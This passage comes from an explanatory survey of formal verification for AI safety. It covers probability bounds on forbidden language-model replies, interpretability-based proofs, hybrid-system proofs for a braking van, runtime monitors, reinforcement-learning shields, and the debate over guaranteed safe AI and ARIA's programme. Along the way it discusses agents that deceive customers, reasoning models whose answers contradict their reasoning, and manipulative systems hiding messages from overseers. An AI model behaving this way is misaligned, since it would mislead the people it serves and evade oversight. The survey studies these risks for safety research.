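The checker has to be reliable too. Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, produces certificates, but its built-in checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic (*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, 2025). Desmartin and colleagues therefore used the proof assistant Imandra to write a checker and prove it correct. It was the first such checker for network verification.

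Most results do not yet come with this assurance. The tool Vehicle carries claims about networks into proof assistants for use in proofs about larger systems. According to *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026), its Imandra version imports these claims as axioms, and importing checked proofs is future work. A bug in the network verifier could then introduce a false axiom into an otherwise correct proof. The competition doesn't require certificates either, though Ladner and colleagues name them as a long-term goal.

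### Bounds on the probability of a forbidden reply

For language models, researchers have had more success with the narrower question of how likely a forbidden reply is for a given prompt. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a reply gives the probability of the whole reply. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses this to calculate bounds on the probability of a forbidden reply.

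Their program keeps a tree of partial replies. At each step it takes the most probable unfinished one, runs the model once to get the probabilities of all next tokens, and adds these as branches. When a reply is complete, a test called an oracle decides whether it is acceptable. If C is the total probability of the acceptable replies found so far and V that of the forbidden ones, the true probability p of an acceptable reply satisfies

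C ≤ p ≤ 1 − V.

Suppose the company wants to know the probability p that its agent will request no payment above 40 in response to a certain prompt. If the program has found acceptable replies with a total probability of 0.70 and forbidden ones with 0.12, then p lies between 0.70 and 0.88, because the remaining 0.18 belongs to replies it has not explored. The bounds are valid no matter when the program stops, and Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of exploration resolves all replies above a given probability with fewer runs of the model.

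The tests covered five open models with 4 to 70 billion weights, using 300 prompts for each of three tasks: leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic text. A prompt counted as risky if the probability of a forbidden reply was above 10%. For toxic text, the method classified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky as random sampling did on the same budget, because random sampling can repeat earlier replies, which adds no information. Llama-3.3-70B was risky on 279 of the 300 toxicity prompts and safe on one, with 20 undecided.

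These bounds are sound and apply to models that no competition tool can handle, but they cover very little. Each applies to one prompt, one set of weights and one way of sampling, and replies were at most 32 tokens long. Even with such short replies, a prompt took about two minutes, and on the toxicity task the average gap between the bounds for the smallest model was 22 percentage points. The number of possible replies grows exponentially with length, and an agent's reasoning and tool calls can run to thousands of tokens. A threshold of 10% would also be far too high for payments. If the company wanted to rule out anything likelier than one in a million, the program would have to explore almost the entire tree.

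Wadhwa and colleagues sampled prompts at random from a collection of adversarial instructions so that they could draw conclusions about many prompts. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the email task were risky for every model. This statistical result applies only to that collection, and an attacker can write a prompt that is not in it.

### Proofs built from an understanding of the network

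Another approach is to find out how a network works and use this knowledge to shorten the proof. Gross and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) on small single-layer transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. The claim to be proved was a lower bound on accuracy, the share of inputs the network gets right.

The simplest proof is to run the network on every input. If the input is four whole numbers from 0 to 63, that takes 64⁴ runs, or about 17 million, and each additional number multiplies the work by 64. If a researcher discovers that the network gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies it to the output, the proof can instead compare numbers in pairs to bound how much attention the smaller ones receive. There are only 4,096 pairs.

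*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which researchers write a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation of how they work, and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A wrong explanation weakens the guarantee but cannot make it false, because the program has to allow for everything the explanation leaves out. The strength of the guarantee therefore also measures how good the explanation is. Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) have also worked on this method.

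The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call "compounding structureless errors". An explanation never accounts for every weight, and the remainder looks like noise. In practice such noise mostly cancels out, but a proof has to cover the worst case. A hundred unexplained effects of size 0.01 would typically add up to about 0.1 if they were random and independent, but their worst-case total is 1. Over many layers, this can make the guaranteed accuracy too low to be useful. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates for the typical case, which might scale better but would not be proofs.

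Even a good accuracy bound doesn't identify which inputs the network fails on. A network with a proven accuracy of 99% could still fail on exactly the inputs an attacker would choose.

### Why nobody can state "does not deceive"

Even if all these technical problems were solved and a verifier could prove any claim about a large language model, it would still need a set P of acceptable outputs to prove that the company's agent never deceives customers, and there is no accepted definition of P for deception. Rice's theorem would not prevent such a proof, because a fixed network with limits on the length of its prompts and replies has only finitely many possible prompts and replies.

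The agent might write "Your refund left our account on Tuesday." Whether this is true depends on what happened at the bank, which is not part of the weights or the prompt. The sentence is false but not deceptive if the agent is repeating a mistake from the company's records. It is true but still deceptive if the refund did leave on Tuesday and the agent knows that the bank sent it back on Wednesday.

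A better definition would compare what the agent says with what it believes. This requires a formula that computes a network's beliefs from its internal numbers, and another that determines whether the agent is trying to make the customer believe something else. Researchers can train a second network to guess both, but a proof would then be about those guesses. The toxicity results have the same limitation because their oracle is a trained classifier. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has "no complete formal specification" and that their guarantees hold only relative to the chosen oracle.

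An agent's written reasoning is easier to read than the network itself, but it may not be a reliable record of the agent's beliefs. Wadhwa and colleagues tested whether two reasoning models' answers followed from their reasoning. For cases in which a model had drafted secure code in its reasoning, they calculated bounds on the probability that its answer would contain insecure code. That probability was above 10% in 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for the other. A rule that the answer must match the reasoning would catch some of these mismatches, at least for code, but it would not catch an agent that tells the same lie in both.

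## Proofs about physical consequences

A proof that a self-driving van never hits anything can only be about a mathematical model of the van, its brakes and the road. A prover can show that every run of the model is safe, but people have to take measurements to find out whether the real van can do anything the model leaves out. This is harder than checking a model of software, because brakes wear out and roads get wet.

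### A van with weak brakes

A van that travels at speed v and slows down at a constant rate b stops after a distance of

v² / (2b).

A van travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and braking at 5 m/s² stops in 20²/(2 · 5) = 40 m. If an obstacle is 45 m ahead, it is easy to prove that the van stops in time. But if the road is wet and the brakes only achieve 4 m/s², the van needs 50 m and hits the obstacle at √(400 − 2 · 4 · 45) ≈ 6.3 m/s, or about 23 km/h. The proof is still valid, but its assumption that the van brakes at 5 m/s² is false on the wet road.

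The developers could instead prove the van safe for every braking rate of at least 4 m/s². Researchers call this model a sound over-approximation because it includes everything the real van does on wet and dry roads, and more. The van then has to keep a gap of 50 m even on a dry road, where 40 m would be enough. A broader model holds in more conditions but restricts the van more. If the model also has to cover ice, where braking might fall to 1 m/s², the gap grows to 200 m and the van can hardly drive in a town.

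### KeYmaera X

KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with the step-by-step decisions of a computer. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, lists robots that avoid obstacles, railway systems and the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X among its uses. The user describes a system as a small program that can contain differential equations, which state how fast quantities change. For a braking van at position x, the program is

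{x′ = v, v′ = −b & v ≥ 0}.

The position changes at rate v and the speed falls at rate b, for as long as the speed is not negative. Claims have the form P → [α]Q, which works like the Hoare triple {P} α {Q} except that the program α can include continuous motion. If the obstacle is at position m, then Q is x ≤ m, and a suitable P is

v² ≤ 2b(m − x).

The proof does not require solving the equations. While the van brakes, the left side of the inequality changes at the rate 2v · (−b) = −2bv, and so does the right side, so if the inequality holds at the start, it holds throughout. Since v² is never negative and b is positive, m − x cannot be negative, so the van never passes the obstacle. With a 45 m gap, the starting condition holds for b = 5 (400 ≤ 450) but fails for b = 4 (400 > 360).

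A real controller also decides when to accelerate, and it makes decisions only at intervals. Suppose it decides every half second and the van can accelerate at 2 m/s². If the van accelerates from 20 m/s, it covers 10.25 m before the next decision and reaches 21 m/s. Braking at 5 m/s², it then needs another 44.1 m to stop. The controller may therefore accelerate only if the gap is at least 54.35 m. Engineers call the set of permitted choices a control envelope. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study of safety rules for self-driving cars, proves an envelope safe and then derives specific controllers that stay inside it, so the safety proof also covers them. A neural network could also choose the acceleration, as long as something keeps its choices within the envelope.

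Writing a model down also exposes assumptions. Platzer's example is the claim that a bouncing ball never rises above its starting height. The claim is false if the ball is thrown upwards, so the corrected version has to assume a starting speed of zero.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, applied the method to a neural network that drives a car on a simulated highway. They proved that the car avoids collisions however long the trip lasts, even if its reaction time and braking force vary. The model has a single lane with cars ahead and behind, so the proof does not cover a car that cuts in from the side. They also found that the simulator did not match the written specification, and they still found numerous counterexamples after trying to fix this. If a model can fail to match a simulator, whose code anyone can read, a mismatch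 with a real road is at least as likely.

### Checking the model while the van drives

ModelPlex, a part of KeYmaera X, produces monitors that compare a running system with its model. A monitor takes two states, measured before and after a short interval, and tests whether some run of the model leads from the first to the second. If so, the safety proof also applies to the second state. ModelPlex derives this test from the model through a separate proof, so nobody has to write it by hand.

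Suppose the van brakes from 20 m/s and the model assumes at least 5 m/s². After half a second its speed should be at most 17.5 m/s, but with the weaker brakes it is 18 m/s. The model doesn't allow that speed at that point, so the monitor raises an alarm. By then the obstacle is 35.5 m away and the van needs 40.5 m to stop, so it still hits the obstacle.

*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) proves that ModelPlex detects such deviations at the earliest possible moment, when a fallback could still recover according to the model. That is little help here, because the fallback is to brake and the model is wrong about the brakes. If the van had braked hard at a traffic light that morning, the monitor would have raised the alarm then, and the van could have left longer gaps for the rest of the day.

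Sensor error limits what a monitor can detect. If the speedometer can be wrong by 0.5 m/s, a reading of 18 m/s might mean a true speed of 17.5 m/s. A monitor that allows for this error will not raise an alarm if 17.5 m/s is acceptable.

Monitors can also check a controller's decisions before they take effect. Platzer describes wrapping a learned controller in a "verified safety sandbox", which works like a guard on tool calls. The controller proposes an acceleration, the monitor checks it against the safety envelope, and a fallback such as braking replaces any proposal the envelope doesn't allow. This keeps the system within the envelope however badly the network was trained, but the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model that defines the envelope and of the measured distance to the obstacle.

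### Shields for reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning agent has to try actions before it knows which are harmful. In 2018 Alshiekh and colleagues proposed adding a shield, which blocks dangerous actions during and after training. *RECREG* (2026) explains that classical shields are computed from a safety specification and a model of the environment.

Suppose a warehouse robot is moving down a corridor towards a wall. At each step it can raise its speed by one, keep it or lower it by one, and then it moves a number of squares equal to its new speed. Its speed is 2 and there are five free squares ahead. If it speeds up to 3, two squares remain. At the next step it can slow only to 2, which uses both squares, and at the step after that it has to move at least one more square, into the wall. The shield therefore has to block the increase in speed two steps before the crash.

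To find such actions in advance, a program first marks every state in which the robot has crashed. It then marks every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until there are no more states to mark. The shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state. Every unmarked state has at least one action left, so in the model the robot can go on safely forever.

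If the floor is slippery, the model needs to include the probability of a skid, and the shield keeps the probability of a crash below a chosen limit. Developers rarely know these probabilities exactly, so *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs shields for a range of possible values. The shield allows every strategy that is safe under the worst values in that range and blocks all others.

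The range can come from trials. If the robot skids in 50 of 1,000 independent trials, a standard statistical bound puts the true rate below about 10% with 99% confidence. With 5,000 skids in 100,000 trials, the limit falls to about 5.5%, so the shield can allow more actions. In the experiments, agents earned higher rewards with more samples. But somebody has to run the trials before this shield can protect the robot, and the confidence level no longer holds if the floor gets wetter later.

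Other recent methods try to do without a model. *RECREG* guarantees safety from the start of training if the environment's probabilities are known exactly. Its model-free version learns to estimate how dangerous each situation is and guarantees only that the estimates converge to the right values, which does not protect against early mistakes. *ProSh* (2025) has a guarantee that depends only on the quality of a similar learned estimate, called a backup critic, but its theoretical results concentrate on environments without randomness. Ensuring safety early in training, when the critic is still poor, remains future work.

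*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says shields are little used because building the models takes expertise in formal methods and a lot of engineering. Its software connects shield construction to standard training tools. This removes much of the programming work, but the user still needs an accurate model.

### Provably safe and guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach from vans and robots to the most powerful AI systems. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro called provable safety the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI). One of their examples is a DNA synthesizer that comes with a proof that it cannot make dangerous pathogens.

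Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, described a family of approaches with three parts:

- The world model describes what would happen as a result of each output the AI system might give.
- The safety specification states which of these consequences are acceptable.
- The verifier checks that the system's outputs meet the specification according to the world model, possibly with a bound on the probability of failure.

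For the van, the world model would contain the equations of motion and the range of braking rates, and the specification would be x ≤ m. The AI system would propose a route and speeds, which would take effect only after the verifier approved them. The same arrangement could cover a plan for running an electricity grid.

Tegmark has since put more emphasis on software. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) proposes that people use their most powerful neural networks to write programs that come with proofs, and not deploy the networks themselves. If somebody discovers a new algorithm for flying a rocket to a space station, Tegmark says we should ask for the code and verify it. At the time, AI systems could write both program and proof for 82% of test specifications in Dafny and 27% in Lean, and these rates have probably risen a lot since. But a proof that a program flies a rocket safely would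 also need a model of the rocket, and these benchmark results don't measure whether AI systems can produce one.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the larger programme will not deliver strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. Nora Ammann, who now directs a government programme based on the idea, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the larger programme deserves serious investment, though she does not claim that it will certainly succeed.

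**Proofs are about symbols.** Dickson's first premise is that no engineered system in the physical world comes with a proof of how it will behave. The software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars was guaranteed to be free of certain internal bugs, but not to land the rover successfully. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. If the risks are additive, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

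Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about models, but argues that a model can be accurate without being exact, like the claim that the van brakes at 4 m/s² or more. She adds that a runtime monitor can switch to a safer mode if observations contradict the model. A commenter on her essay calls it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible, and says monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The objection to monitoring is wrong, because a monitor tests the assumption that the proof leaves open. Whether a useful over-approximation is feasible depends on the case. One exists for a van on a wet road, but perhaps not for the same van on ice.

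**Biology is too complex.** Dickson argues that to predict whether a new virus would harm people, one would have to simulate the virus and a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, so a year of its life would take nearly 10¹⁸ times as much simulation, even if human cells were as simple as that one.

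Ammann replies that nobody needs to predict the whole course of a disease. To show that a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and to model whether the pair could let the virus in. Each model would cover a patch of membrane only 100 nanometres in radius. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because over-approximations usually rule out some safe cases.

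Zac Hatfield-Dodds thinks even this is far out of reach. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that it would require quantum chemistry and "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since nobody knows what much of our DNA and RNA does. Ammann concedes that her wider plan for defence against pathogens is too hard for current capabilities. Her reply shows that Dickson required more than is necessary, but not that anyone can meet the weaker requirement. Dickson also mentions DNA that somebody inserts directly into human cells, which a test for viral entry would not catch.

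A commenter on Dickson's post points out that the original proposal was even narrower and concerned machines that cannot make certain known pathogens. Proving that a synthesizer rejects every sequence on a list does not require a model of the human body, but the proof gives no protection against a dangerous sequence that is not on the list.

Society is too complex to model precisely enough for a proof. Dickson gives the example of proving that a chatbot never misinforms anyone. Its developers would have to model everyone who might read its messages, and even a genuine photograph can mislead people when it appears out of context.

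Ammann largely accepts this. She does not think the approach suits chatbots, or any problem that depends on what particular people do, unless their actions average out across a large group. She recommends it for well-understood domains such as electricity grids and supply chains. Together, many such narrow applications could cover a wide range of problems, and securing critical infrastructure would limit the damage a hostile AI system could do.

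However, Ammann also wants to contain AI systems that are clever enough to manipulate the people who read their answers. Another commenter on the essay asks how anyone could over-approximate human psychology. Ammann's proposal avoids the question by requiring the system to prove that its answer is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit and leaves little room for a hidden message. A maths problem may have a single answer, but an electricity grid usually has many acceptable schedules. The operators could ask for the cheapest one and fix a rule for ties, though proving that a schedule is the cheapest may be much harder than proving it safe. The commenter also asks what share of valuable work could meet such conditions, and there is no good answer yet.

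Even a perfect model needs data about the current state of the world, and nobody can measure that state completely. Dickson cites a Google project that mapped one-millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

Ammann replies that only exact predictions require complete data. The van's developers don't need to know the temperature of each brake pad if they know that the van's deceleration under braking never falls below 4 m/s². Using such bounds works well when small uncertainties stay small. If an uncertainty doubles at every step, it is about a thousand times larger after ten steps, and the model soon allows almost any outcome. Ammann therefore excludes domains dominated by chaotic dynamics.

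**Estimates are not guarantees.** According to Dickson, supporters of the programme hope to guarantee failure rates of 0%, while real engineering only produces estimates. Agustín Martínez Suñé calls this description inaccurate, because a safety specification can itself contain probabilities. A verifier could prove, for example, that

P(crash) ≤ δ

for every world model in a given set. This is a firm claim about the models even though it allows for crashes. Ammann also describes a weaker kind of proof, which shows only that a calculated bound would become correct with enough computing time.

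The reply corrects Dickson's account, but a probabilistic proof still depends on its model. If the van's model understates how often roads freeze, the proved bound is too low. Small risks also add up. If δ is one in a million for each stop, the risk over 1,000 stops is at most 0.1%, but for a fleet that makes a million stops the bound reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

Dickson expects that any guarantees will cover only short periods. Ammann thinks short periods may be enough if a simple backup controller is always ready to take over. The verifier then only has to show that the more capable controller will leave the system in a state from which the backup can recover. The van's 54.35 m rule works this way. It lets the network accelerate for half a second only if braking would still prevent a crash afterwards.

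A buyer cannot easily tell whether a DNA synthesizer matches the design that was proved safe. It might have a manufacturing defect or a secret backdoor, and Dickson doubts that even taking it apart would be enough to tell. Users of an online chatbot have no machine to inspect. He concludes that any guarantee would need continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

Ammann responds with cryptographic authentication, in which special hardware confirms which system is running and that nobody has changed it. She acknowledges that users then have to trust the hardware. The original proposals include sensors that erase a device's secret keys when somebody tampers with it. Such measures could show that the van runs the verified controller, but not that its brake pads are in good condition.

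Dickson argues that AI will help too late. He accepts that AI is getting better at proofs, but he thinks the hard parts are modelling and specification, on which experts have already spent millions of hours. An AI system that could overcome these obstacles might be the one people need protection from. Ammann expects AI assistants to help experts write models much as they already help programmers write code, with people still checking the result. The Signal proofs do not settle this disagreement, because the hardware modelled for them was a processor that people had designed and documented.

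### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest planned test of these ideas was the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, funded by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The plan was to develop modelling tools, train AI systems to use them, and demonstrate the result on real problems such as energy networks and clinical trials. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) reported that nine teams would work on applications.

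The programme has since changed course twice. In November 2025 it abandoned an £18 million plan to fund its own machine-learning organisation and moved the money to tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the past year had exceeded his expectations, so he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without ARIA's help. ARIA then dropped its planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority. Existing projects could finish, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains whose team had interviewed more than 80 industry members.

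One reason is that a gatekeeper, the verifier through which powerful AI systems were supposed to act, protects the public only if people cannot get an equally dangerous system without one. According to the web page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme, progress has disproved the hypothesis that such systems might not become openly available. Ammann adds in the revised thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient instead.

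These reasons do not include modelling the physical world proving too difficult, so the change does not confirm Dickson's argument, but it does mean that the programme's main demonstrations will not test it. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It also has a continuing call for proposals from teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a separate team attacks the results. In an earlier American military programme, verified software withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. Those tests showed that attackers could not break into the verified parts, but they did not show that the helicopter would fly safely.

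Work on proofs about physical consequences is still mainly theoretical. ARIA lists 22 funded projects that are developing languages for world models, specifications and certificates. The inequality v² ≤ 2b(m − x) is a simple certificate for the van, because anyone who checks that it stays true knows that the van stops in time. For a power grid with a neural controller, it may be impossible to write such a formula by hand. Ammann's thesis proposes training a second neural network to serve as the certificate and then checking it. Checking the certificate should be far easier than finding it, but would still involve the difficulties of proving things about neural networks. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann has left open whether there will be another call for applications before then.
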